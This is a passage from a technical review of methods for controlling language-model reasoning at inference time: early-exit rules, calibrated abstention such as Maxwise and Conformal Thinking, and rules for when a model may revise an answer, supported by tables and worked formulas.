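| Questions | Saved by fixed limit | Saved by single signals | Saved by LearnStop | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 34.1% | 19.8% | 45.7% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
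| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice math) | 18.7% | 9.0% | 29.1% | 90.1% | 87.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 16.6% | 26.0% | 75.7% | 73.6% |

The single signals, certified together as one rule, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. They sometimes indicate confidence in a wrong answer, so meeting the 5% limit requires a strict cutoff that rarely ends the reasoning early.

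The fixed limit did better than LearnStop on MMLU-Pro with all four models, partly because the models get 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even with full reasoning, and stopping early on these can't lose a right answer. A fixed limit does badly when some right answers come late. On GPQA-Diamond, a tenth of the Qwen3 models' eventual right answers settle only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A single limit has to allow for these late answers, and it saved less than 5%.

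Provisional answers also use tokens. They averaged 4 to 11 tokens when the software stopped them at the first line break, but up to 43 when it let the model keep explaining. If each one used 48 tokens, LearnStop's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B would fall from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the 33.1% for the fixed limit.

Stopping early can cost much more through a commercial interface that charges for resending the trace. In the question about Allen's age, stopping at 768 tokens after six provisional answers generates 796 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. But the software has to send the partial trace for each provisional answer and again each time the reasoning resumes, which adds up to 3,328 tokens. If these cost a quarter as much as generated tokens, the total cost is equivalent to 1,628 generated tokens, about 50% more than full reasoning.

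This matters much less for an operator who runs the model and can reuse the stored trace. In tests on such a system, average response time fell roughly in line with the number of tokens generated.

An operator should therefore start with a fixed limit, which needs no training data beyond the calibration set, and add a learned rule only if it saves more on the same questions at the same prices. Either rule needs recalibrating when the questions change. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed limit calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of questions on MATH-500, and LearnStop lost 21.6%, both far above the intended 5%. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss below 5% in every such transfer Dong and colleagues tested.

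### Telling a model not to reason

A simpler method would be to tell the model to answer directly. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. A separate model judged whether the visible text before each answer contained a step of reasoning. With thinking turned off or at the lowest available setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

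| Type of question | Visible reasoning, thinking off | Visible reasoning, strict instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over the models that can turn thinking off completely. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions barely changed. The type of answer seems to matter even when the problem is the same. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice math questions as yes-or-no questions for Qwen3-32B, visible reasoning fell from 87% to 37% and accuracy stayed about the same.

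A stronger intervention is to start the model's response with "The answer is" and make it continue from there. This lowered average accuracy across four models on open-ended questions from 83.8% to 32.8%. Much of the reasoning that models write when told not to reason may therefore be necessary.

An early-exit rule also forces the model to answer, so it can cut off necessary work. Dong and colleagues found that two DeepSeek-R1 models ended their GSM8K traces after fewer than 200 tokens on average and then worked out the solution in the response. When forced to give a short answer at the end of the trace, the models were 6 and 13 points less accurate than when they responded normally.

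### Fewer errors or just fewer tokens

Early exit could reduce errors by keeping a right answer that the model would otherwise replace, but this did not happen often in Dong and colleagues' tests. Their reported losses and accuracies imply that, with the Qwen3 models, LearnStop lost the right answer on 2.6% to 3.6% of GSM8K and MATH-500 questions and rescued it on about 0.2% to 0.8%. On MMLU-Pro, it lost about 3% and rescued 0.4% to 1.5%. LearnStop saved tokens, but it lost at least about twice as many right answers as it rescued.

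Caldarella and colleagues similarly found that common early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce harmful overthinking. This is probably because the methods stop the reasoning when an answer looks stable or confident, which is when further reasoning is least likely to change it. They let the model continue when it is wavering between a right answer and a wrong one.

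Training may work better on some tasks. AdaptThink, a model trained to skip reasoning on easy questions, used 56% fewer tokens than its base model on MATH-500 and was slightly more accurate (89.9% compared with 89.0%). But on MMLU-Pro it got 9.5% of questions wrong that the base model got right.

None of these exits produces an "unknown". The system always returns an answer, so coverage stays at 100% and wrong answers look like any others. In LearnStop's training, stopping on a wrong answer counts as safe if full reasoning would also have been wrong. This makes sense for saving tokens, but a high score can then indicate either a settled right answer or a question the model would get wrong anyway, so an operator can't use the same score to decide when to abstain. Conformal Thinking, a related method, has a separate cutoff for giving up.

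## Giving up on a question part-way through

A rule for giving up ends the reasoning when a right answer looks unlikely and returns "unknown" instead of the model's current answer. This saves tokens on questions where the model is failing, whereas early exits mostly save them on questions where it has settled on an answer. Giving up can also remove errors, but it may stop the model when a little more reasoning would have produced the right answer.

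A model can fail because it is unable to solve a problem that has an answer, or because the user left out something the answer depends on, such as the price of the eggs in a question about a farmer's earnings. A rule that detects one of these situations can easily miss the other.

### Putting a value on abstention

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action that the system can take at any token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward *r* between 0 and 1, which represents how useful the fallback is. After *t* tokens, the chance that the trace will end in a right answer is

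$$V_t = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid \text{question and first } t \text{ tokens})$$

and the system gives up as soon as *V* falls below *r*. This *r* plays the same role as the earlier threshold *w*/(1 + *w*), so a penalty of *w* = 3 for a wrong answer corresponds to *r* = 0.75.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a model has a 55% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. At token 50, half of its traces set up the right equation, which raises their chance to 90%. The other half set up a wrong one and drop to 20%. Answering every time earns 0.55 on average. A check before the first token earns the same, because 55% is above *r* and the system never abstains. A system that keeps checking gives up on the bad half and earns

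$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Per 100 problems, it loses 10 right answers and avoids 40 wrong ones.

By the same reasoning, this rule never does worse than always answering. When the system gives up, it receives *r* instead of a continuation worth less than *r*, and otherwise it behaves as before. The average reward therefore can't fall, and it rises if the system ever abstains.

The gain in the example depends on the sudden drop from 55% to 20%. If the chance had fallen gradually, the system would have given up at just under 50%, where continuing is worth almost as much as abstaining. Davidov and colleagues put a bound on this gain. If no single token changes the chance by more than 2 percentage points, giving up on 40% of traces part-way through adds at most 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 to the average reward.

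### Traces that recover

A low chance of success can rise again. Suppose a trace has a 45% chance at token 50, and by token 100 the model will either have found the key step, which guarantees success, or have missed it, which guarantees failure. With *r* at 0.5, the system gives up at token 50 and earns 0.5. A system that checks only once, at token 100, keeps the 45% of traces that succeed and abstains on the rest:

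$$0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

The later check wins by 0.225. In general, Davidov and colleagues show that

$$\text{reward}_{\text{continuous}} \;\geq\; \text{reward}_{\text{check at } k} \;-\; E\big[\mathbb{1}\{\text{gave up before } k\}\,\max(V_k - r,\, 0)\big]$$

where *V*ₖ is the chance of success at the fixed check. The last term is the "expected recovery surplus", the value of traces that the continuous rule abandons but that would have recovered by token *k*. If traces never recover once they fall below *r*, the term is zero and the continuous rule does at least as well as the fixed check. It is also zero for a check before the first token, since nothing can have been abandoned by then.

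This reward does not penalize token use, so a system with perfect estimates would do best to complete the answer and then decide whether to return it. The case for giving up early therefore depends on the tokens saved. The paper also proves that its rule is the best possible when the model is optimal, but an optimal model's chance of success never changes along the traces it writes, so there would be no failing traces to abandon part-way.

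### From a perfect estimate to a probe

The proofs assume an exact value of *V*, but in the experiments a probe on the model's hidden states estimates it at every token. Davidov and colleagues trained this probe on completed traces, with every position labeled by whether the trace's final answer was right. If 30 of 100 traces that pass through similar states end correctly, the probe should learn to output about 0.3 for those states. A correct intermediate result doesn't count if the model later abandons it.

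The paper's introduction states that a lower *r* gives higher selective accuracy, which is backwards. Raising *r* makes the system abandon more traces and keep only those more likely to lead to a correct answer. In the paper's results on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, selective accuracy was 92% when the system abstained on 10% of questions and 99% when it abstained on 90%. A higher *r* also saves more tokens, but the system gives fewer correct answers overall.

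The largest gains came on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level math problems. Davidov and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives their results at 90% abstention as counts per 1,000 questions. The single check is the best of their alternative methods that decide whether to abstain at one fixed point, which was before the first token for Phi-3 and at token 100 for Qwen.

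| Model and rule | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, always answers | 160 | 840 | 0 |
| Phi-3, single check | 34 | 66 | 900 |
| Phi-3, continuous checks | 64 | 36 | 900 |
| Qwen, always answers | 430 | 570 | 0 |
| Qwen, single check | 75 | 25 | 900 |
| Qwen, continuous checks | 91 | 9 | 900 |

For Phi-3, continuous checking removes 804 wrong answers and 96 right ones, or about eight wrong answers for each right one. For Qwen, it removes 561 wrong answers and 339 right ones, a ratio of less than two to one. Qwen's remaining answers are much more reliable than Phi-3's, but the tradeoff is much worse for Qwen because it had more right answers to lose. A perfect signal would have kept all 430 of Qwen's right answers while abstaining on only 570 questions.

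According to the plain-language summary of *Knowing When to Quit*, the method nearly doubles the accuracy of the answers the model gives on the hardest problems. This matches the rise from 34% to 64% for Phi-3, but a reader could easily miss that the model also gives fewer right answers, 64 per 1,000 questions instead of the 160 it would give with no rule.

On easier questions, the rule removes about as many right answers as wrong ones. Phi-3 gets 87% of GSM8K questions right without abstaining. When it abstains on 10% of questions, 92% of its remaining answers are right, so per 1,000 questions it loses about 42 right answers and avoids about 58 wrong ones. Qwen starts at 88%, and it loses about 52 right answers and avoids about 48 wrong ones. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about as bad as a right answer is good.

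Checking before the first token saves the most on each abandoned question, because the model writes nothing. Continuous checking kept 63% to 86% of that saving when the system abstained on 10% of questions, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. On average, the system gave up in the first half of the trace.

Many of the stops came early. When the system abstained on 60% to 80% of GSM8K questions, the median abandoned trace was only 9 to 14 tokens long, too short for much reasoning to have gone wrong. Yet a probe trained for token 20 was almost useless. At 70% abstention, the best single check at that token gave Phi-3 a selective accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 97.5% for continuous checking. Many of the earliest stops may have been close to random, with later checks doing most of the useful filtering. Alternatively, training on every token may simply have produced a better probe.

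The method tolerates some error in the estimates. Since the experiments set the cutoff to produce a chosen abstention rate, only the ranking of traces matters. Adding random noise as large as the normal spread of the scores lowered selective accuracy by 1% to 2% on GSM8K and by more on OlympiadBench. A probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

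The experiments didn't compare stopping early with checking the finished answer, so they don't show how that choice affects the number of errors and right answers. They also didn't include models trained to write long traces and correct themselves, which are presumably the most likely to recover from a bad start.

### Counting signs of missing information

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules meant to stop a model that is working on an ill-posed question, one that lacks the information needed to answer it. In the full version of one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The ill-posed version keeps only the final question, which is how much she makes every day at the farmers' market.

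Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway. Across 12 models with no stopping rule, the abstention rate on ill-posed questions ranged from 0.5% to 9%, depending on the question set. Xie and colleagues therefore count phrases in the reasoning trace that suggest the question can't be answered. To find these phrases, they trained a classifier on 800 pairs of traces, each pair from a complete GSM8K question and a version with information removed, to tell the two apart by short sequences of words. Of the 740 sequences that were consistently useful, they kept 102 that clearly express impossibility, guesswork or missing information, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information".

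"Maybe" and "wait" aren't on the list. Models also write them while solving ordinary problems, and adding such phrases didn't reliably improve the results.

The system checks every 250 tokens and divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens. It needs a cutoff for this density, and the difficulty is that a long trace gets many checks. A 5,000-token trace gets 20. If each check had a 5% chance of a false stop and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false stop would be

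$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Real checks on one trace overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

### Maxwise

Xie and colleagues' Maxwise algorithm handles this by calibrating on the highest density that each trace ever reaches:

1. Run the model on *n* answerable questions and record the phrase density at every check.
2. For each trace, keep only the maximum.
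3. Sort the maxima from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable rate of false stops.
4. On a new question, stop as soon as the density exceeds that value.

With 99 calibration questions and α at 5%, the cutoff is the 95th lowest maximum, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. Under exchangeability, the maximum for a new answerable question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the cutoff at most 5% of the time. A trace exceeds the cutoff at some check exactly when its maximum does, so the 5% limit applies to the whole trace, however many checks it gets.

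Suppose the cutoff is 0.012 phrases per token. After 250 tokens, a new trace contains two phrases, a density of 0.008, so the model continues. After 500 tokens, it contains seven, a density of 0.014, so the system stops. It can then return "unknown" or ask the user for the missing information.

Calibration doesn't require ill-posed questions, which helps because nobody can list all the ways users will leave out information. The method also works with a commercial model if the company shows users the reasoning trace.

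Renewal, an alternative rule from the same paper, instead corrects the strictness of each check. It measures the gaps between phrases in ordinary traces and stops if the phrases arrive too fast. If the gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then after *t* tokens the expected number of phrases is about *t*/μ, and the test statistic is

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

where *N*ₜ is the actual number. For 20 checks and an overall rate of 5%, each check may have a false-stop rate of only 0.26%, which means stopping when *Z* exceeds about 2.8. If μ and σ are both 200 tokens, the expected number after 1,000 tokens is 5, and the system stops at 12. This calculation treats the gaps and the checks as independent, which they aren't, so Xie and colleagues present it as an approximation without an exact guarantee.

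### What happens when the questions change

Xie and colleagues calibrated their rules on 200 GSM8K questions and tested them on four other sets. GSM-MC consists of GSM8K problems with one key value removed. UMWP has simpler word problems, MiP has harder ones from MATH-500, and the fourth has high-school and college math questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

They compared Maxwise and Renewal with three other signals, all calibrated for 5% false stops: the length of the trace, DEER's confidence in a trial answer, and the entropy of the trial answer. Each cell below shows the percentage of answerable questions that the rule stopped, then the percentage of ill-posed questions that it stopped, both averaged over 12 models.

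| Signal or rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 / 32 | 1 / 9 | 21 / 62 | 13 / 40 |
| DEER's confidence | 5 / 37 | 2 / 19 | 17 / 62 | 20 / 53 |
| Entropy | 5 / 45 | 1 / 15 | 19 / 55 | 3 / 15 |
| Renewal | 4 / 70 | 3 / 47 | 1 / 71 | 1 / 66 |
| Maxwise | 5 / 71 | 6 / 49 | 3 / 73 | 3 / 75 |

Maxwise stopped on 49% to 75% of ill-posed questions, with false stops between 3% and 6%. On three of the four sets, prompts telling the model to answer only if confident, or to criticize unreasonable problems, changed the abstention rate on ill-posed questions by only about one percentage point. On MMLU math, the prompts raised it from 0.5% to 12% and 15%, still far below Maxwise's rate, and the confidence prompt also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 5 points.

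GSM-MC gives the fairest comparison of the signals because its questions resemble the calibration set and all five rules have similar false-stop rates there. DEER's confidence detected 37% of the ill-posed questions, and Maxwise detected 71%.

Length and confidence produced many false stops on the harder questions. Harder problems require longer traces, and the model takes longer to become confident, so normal difficulty can trigger a cutoff learned on arithmetic. Phrase counts were more stable because complaints about missing information don't increase as much with difficulty.

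Probes performed worst. Xie and colleagues trained a probe on each of four models to recognize ill-posed questions. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on held-out GSM8K data, but with cutoffs set for 5% false stops on GSM8K, they stopped the models on 31% to 44% of the answerable questions in MiP and MMLU math. Maxwise stopped the same models on 1% to 6%.

This seems to conflict with how well Davidov and colleagues' probe transferred between datasets, but the two probes learned different things and were tested differently. One learned whether an answer would be right, and the other whether a question had been stripped of information. Selective accuracy at a given abstention rate depends on the ranking of scores, which can hold up on new questions even if every score shifts. Such a shift can change a false-stop rate, because that depends on where the scores fall relative to a fixed cutoff.

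False stops matter more when ill-posed questions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 questions were ill-posed, then at the rates for Qwen3-14B on MMLU math, Maxwise would stop on 43 of the ill-posed questions and 57 of the 950 answerable ones, so more than half of its stops would be false. The probe would stop on 48 ill-posed questions and 386 answerable ones.

A false stop here is any stop on an answerable question, even one the model would have got wrong, so the count overstates how many right answers were lost. The overstatement is probably small on MiP. Qwen3-8B gets over 90% of MATH-500 right, and if the other models are similar, questions they would have got wrong can't make up most of the 17% to 21% stopped under the length and confidence rules.

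The averages also combine very different results from individual models. On UMWP, Maxwise stopped MiMo-7B on 74% of ill-posed questions, with 14% false stops, but stopped DeepSeek-32B on only 4%, with no false stops. One reason is that traces on these simple problems often end before the first check at 250 tokens. Checking every 100 tokens catches more ill-posed questions but raises Maxwise's false stops.

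With the same phrases and cutoff used for GSM8K, Maxwise detected about a third of the ill-posed science questions and wrongly stopped on 3% to 6% of the answerable ones. The length rule stopped on 42% of the answerable GPQA questions. Some questions could still be answered after information was removed, but this explains little of Maxwise's low detection rate. GPT-5.4 Pro classified 43 of 50 GPQA examples as unanswerable, and Maxwise stopped on only 36% of those. Counting phrases also can't detect an ill-posed question if the model never mentions that something is missing.

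### One threshold for success and one for giving up

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) combine an early exit with a rule for giving up. The model stops reasoning and returns its answer when its confidence reaches an upper threshold. A lower threshold ends the reasoning when confidence isn't rising fast enough, and the system then hands the question to an expert or another fallback.

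The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its token budget *B*. After ω tokens it is

$$\lambda_-(\omega) = \frac{\lambda_+}{1 + e^{-c(\omega - B/2)}}$$

where λ₊ is the upper threshold and *c* controls how steeply the lower one rises. Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens, λ₊ is 0.9 and *c* is 0.001. The lower threshold is 0.11 after 3,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.79 after 7,000. A model with a confidence of 0.4 may continue at 3,000 tokens, but the system gives up if the confidence is still 0.4 at 5,000.

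To choose the two curves, the operator sets a tolerable risk for each kind of mistake. The procedure tries many settings on questions with known answers and adds a margin to the measured risks because the sample is small. Of the settings that stay within the limits, it picks the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. In tests of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with only 50 calibration questions, settings chosen without the margin often exceeded the limit on new questions, particularly for the lower threshold, while those chosen with it stayed within the limit.

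The risk for confident stops counts wrong answers in the usual way, but the risk for giving up is more lenient than it sounds. If the system gives up at some step, the loss is the share of the remaining steps at which the model's answer would have been right. Suppose 20 steps remained and the model would have been right at only the last five. The system would miss a right answer by giving up, but the loss would be only 0.25. If every mistaken decision to give up were like this, a 5% risk limit would allow the system to miss right answers on 20% of questions. Wang and colleagues chose this measure so that an occasional lucky guess wouldn't count as a solution, but it also gives less weight to problems that the model solves late.

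The savings from the lower threshold depend on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in three proportions, calling a question solvable if Qwen3-8B could answer it within the full budget.

- With three solvable questions for each unsolvable one, the upper threshold produced most of the savings, and the lower one added little.
- With equal numbers, or three unsolvable questions for each solvable one, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

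In the combined system, most solvable questions ended at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones at the lower, as they should under a good rule. But the paper's accuracy figures count an abstention as wrong, so they don't show how much more reliable the system was on the answers it did give.

Using both thresholds weakens the guarantee on wrong answers. Suppose that with the upper threshold alone, a model gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong, a rate of 8%. Adding the lower threshold makes the model give up on 400 of those questions, which prevents 20 errors. The model now makes fewer errors in total, but it gets 60 of the remaining 600 questions wrong, a rate of 10%. Searching for both thresholds jointly could give a stronger guarantee but would require much more computation during calibration.

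The lower threshold is also sensitive to trace length. When Wang and colleagues calibrated it on short traces and tested it on long ones, it did not control the risk reliably, because a threshold that rises on a short schedule makes the model give up too soon on problems that need more reasoning.

### A failing trace or an unanswerable question

"Unsolvable" in *Conformal Thinking* means that a particular model can't reach the answer within a particular budget. Davidov and colleagues likewise assume that every question has an answer, and they estimate whether a given reasoning trace will reach it. A stronger model, a larger budget or another attempt might succeed. None of these will help if the question leaves out a fact needed to answer it, such as how many eggs Janet's ducks lay.

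| Method | What it detects | What it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues' rule | A trace likely to end in a wrong answer | Hidden states, and completed traces labeled right or wrong | Errors that look like right answers in the hidden states |
| Maxwise | A model writing that information is missing | The text of the trace, and traces from answerable questions | Wrong answers to well-posed questions, and gaps that the model fills in silently |
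| *Conformal Thinking*'s lower threshold | Confidence that rises too slowly | Token probabilities for trial answers, and questions with known answers | Confident errors, and confident answers to ill-posed questions |

The last entry is a practical concern because *Conformal Thinking* uses a confidence signal much like DEER's, which missed 63% of the ill-posed questions in GSM-MC. Maxwise's phrase counting has the opposite weakness, because the trace contains nothing to count if a model makes an arithmetic slip and never doubts the result.

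A system that faces both problems could run both kinds of rule and record which one triggered the stop, so that users can tell whether "unknown" means the model probably can't solve the question or the question is missing something. None of the three papers tests this combination. Two rules that each stop 5% of answerable questions could together stop as many as 10%, so a designer who wants 5% overall has to make each rule stricter, and each will then catch fewer of the questions it should stop.

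## Limiting when an answer may be revised

After a model answers, the system or the user can ask it to reconsider. Reconsidering may fix an error, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. A revision rule specifies when the system may ask for another answer and whether that answer may replace the first.

### Corrections and corruptions

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly. Revision corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and corrupts a share *g* of the right ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the total, so corrections add (1 − *p*)*c* to accuracy and corruptions subtract *pg*:

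$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,c - p\,g$$

This is bookkeeping rather than a theory, so it holds exactly for any set of questions graded before and after revision. Accuracy rises only if

$$c > g \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the ratio of right to wrong answers grows quickly with accuracy. It is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, revision that corrupts more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

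Reitich measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems with two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model solved the problems alone, then again after reading the other's worked solution.

| Model that revised | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 (40%) | 114 of 419 (27%) | 83.8% | 67.4% |
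| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 (80%) | 10 of 173 (6%) | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 fixed 40% of its errors, but it would have had to fix 114 to break even and had only 81. Mistral's accuracy rose greatly, but the same rates would reduce accuracy if it started above *c*/(*c* + *g*), which is 93% here. Starting from 95%, the loss would be about 1.5 points. A more accurate model would probably have different rates, and Reitich stresses that the rates describe a particular operation on particular questions, not a model.

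The system could also return "unknown" whenever the second answer differs from the first. For Llama 3.2, this would lose the 114 right first answers that changed. Of the 81 wrong first answers, it would remove the 32 that became right and any of the other 49 that changed to a different wrong answer. The rule would therefore be worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as bad as a right answer is good if all 49 changed, or 3.6 times if none did.

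A developer can measure *c* and *g* on a calibration set and allow revision only if the predicted change in accuracy is positive. Reitich tried this with Llama 3.2, using two batches of problems to predict a third. The rates predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, so the rule never allowed revision, and accuracy stayed at 84.9%, compared with 64.9% for always revising. This is a good result for the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule can identify cases where revision helps.

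The estimates can become inaccurate if the mix of questions changes. When Reitich reweighted the problems toward a single level of difficulty, predictions for Mistral were off by an average of 7.1 points with one overall pair of rates and 3.8 points with separate rates for each level. Separate rates need more labels, and accurate models make few errors from which to estimate a correction rate. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, so its correction rate will be uncertain even with a fairly large calibration set.

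### Models that review their own work

In the best-known experiments on self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without any new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 answer 200 GSM8K questions, review its answers and then answer again. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183, then to 178 after a second round. When they used the answer key to have GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, the number rose to 195.

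The fall from 191 to 183 isn't enough to determine how often GPT-4 corrupted right answers and how often it corrected wrong ones. As Reitich shows, it could have corrupted 8 answers and corrected none, or corrupted 17 and corrected all 9 of its errors. The version with the answer key protected every right answer, so its score of 195 means that GPT-4 corrected exactly 4 of the 9. A system in use has no answer key, so 195 measures what revision could achieve with a perfect check.

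GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking for a review pushes the model toward one of them. Revision also took three model calls per question. A majority vote among three answers uses the same number of calls, and it raised an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on GSM8K.

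The problem persists in newer models. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested repeated self-correction on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and four others. (That is eight models, although the abstract gives the total as seven.) A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't.

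Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that has the model verify its answer first. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A single round at a 2% corruption rate can't lose more than two points, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. The prompt prevented harm but fixed almost nothing, so an operator could get nearly the same accuracy at lower cost by never asking GPT-4o-mini to revise.

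*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on harder problems, which leave more to correct. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 domains, from math to law, with up to five turns per problem. A response passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist. When models revised without guidance, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first turn to the last.

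With revision, GPT-5's score rose slightly on RefineBench, from 27.5% to 29.1%, but its accuracy fell in Liu and Meng's tests. The accounting identity may explain the difference. At a starting accuracy of 27.5%, the multiplier is 0.38, so revision helps if the correction rate is more than 0.38 times the corruption rate. On questions that GPT-5 nearly always gets right, the same rates would lower accuracy.

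### What should reopen an answer

These results support a rule against revising without new evidence. Lee and colleagues also tested revision with new information. When they told the models which checklist items a response had failed, GPT-5 improved from 27.5% to 79.0% in five turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 94.7%. When they gave feedback on only half of the items, the models fixed those problems but still struggled with the rest. The models could evidently make many of the corrections once they knew which items had failed.

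Ordinary feedback would probably help less than the checklists, because language models wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the answer. More specific feedback is also not always better. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that hints about the location of an error hurt every model tested.

Text can also be new to the model without being good evidence. Mistral's solutions were new to Llama 3.2 and led it to change 114 right answers to wrong ones. Reitich found a similar effect in programming, where Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it revised from the program alone and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral.

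Another model's opinion should therefore count as new evidence only when measured rates favor it, as they did when Mistral read Llama 3.2's solutions. The 357 programs shouldn't have gone back for repair, since they had passed the only available check.

### Revising only after a check fails

Another rule lets the system revise an answer only if a check rejects it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the system tests a candidate answer and, if the test fails, revises, resamples or backtracks.

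Suppose the check rejects a share *r* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones. If revision would correct a share *c*′ of the rejected wrong answers and corrupt a share *g*′ of the rejected right ones, the rates for the whole system are

$$c = r\,c', \qquad g = f\,g'$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, with *c*′ at 40% and *g*′ at 25%. If the same rates apply to every answer, revising all of them lowers accuracy by almost 22 points. Revising only the answers that a check rejects raises accuracy by 0.4 points if the check rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, but lowers it by 0.8 points if the check rejects 10% of right ones. For an accurate model, the check must therefore very rarely reject a right answer.

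Models don't seem to judge their own answers well enough to decide when to revise them. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), when the model revised only the answers it had judged wrong, it broke more answers than it fixed. Revision still largely did more harm than good when the model gave nine verdicts on an answer and revised it if any, if most or if all of them were negative.

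In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right solution in eight attempts on 54.7% of 86 competition math problems, but picked a right one on only 41.9%. A model like this may well produce a correction and then fail to recognize it.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback. It found no earlier study showing successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted language model, except on tasks unusually suited to it. A test suite that never rejects a right program makes *f* zero, so revision can't lower accuracy.

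### How many rounds to allow

Many systems revise a fixed number of times. If *c* and *g* stay the same in every round, accuracy after round *t* is

$$p_t = p^* - (1-c-g)^t\,(p^* - p_0), \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Here *p*₀ is the initial accuracy, and *p*\* is the level at which corrections and corruptions balance. With *c* at 20% and *g* at 5%, *p*\* is 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and 69% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 86%. Under these assumptions, more rounds bring accuracy closer to 80%, but the number of rounds doesn't affect whether revision raises or lowers accuracy.

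*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula of this form and reports that predictions based on a single round closely match later accuracy across various models and datasets. But the rates can change sharply between rounds. For DeepSeek-R1 on RefineBench, the reported shares of responses that changed imply a corruption rate of about 6% in the first revision and 43% in the second, so testing only the first revision would have badly underestimated the risk of allowing a second.

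Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, replace the fixed number with a threshold on quality. Their system gives each program a score *x* between 0 and 1. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and one that passes scores higher if it uses less time and memory. The system keeps the best program so far, so *x* can't fall. If a perfect score is worth β and another round costs *k*, the system should continue when

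$$\beta \times E[\text{increase in } x] > k$$

For example, if a perfect score is worth $0.10 and a round costs $0.01, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.1.

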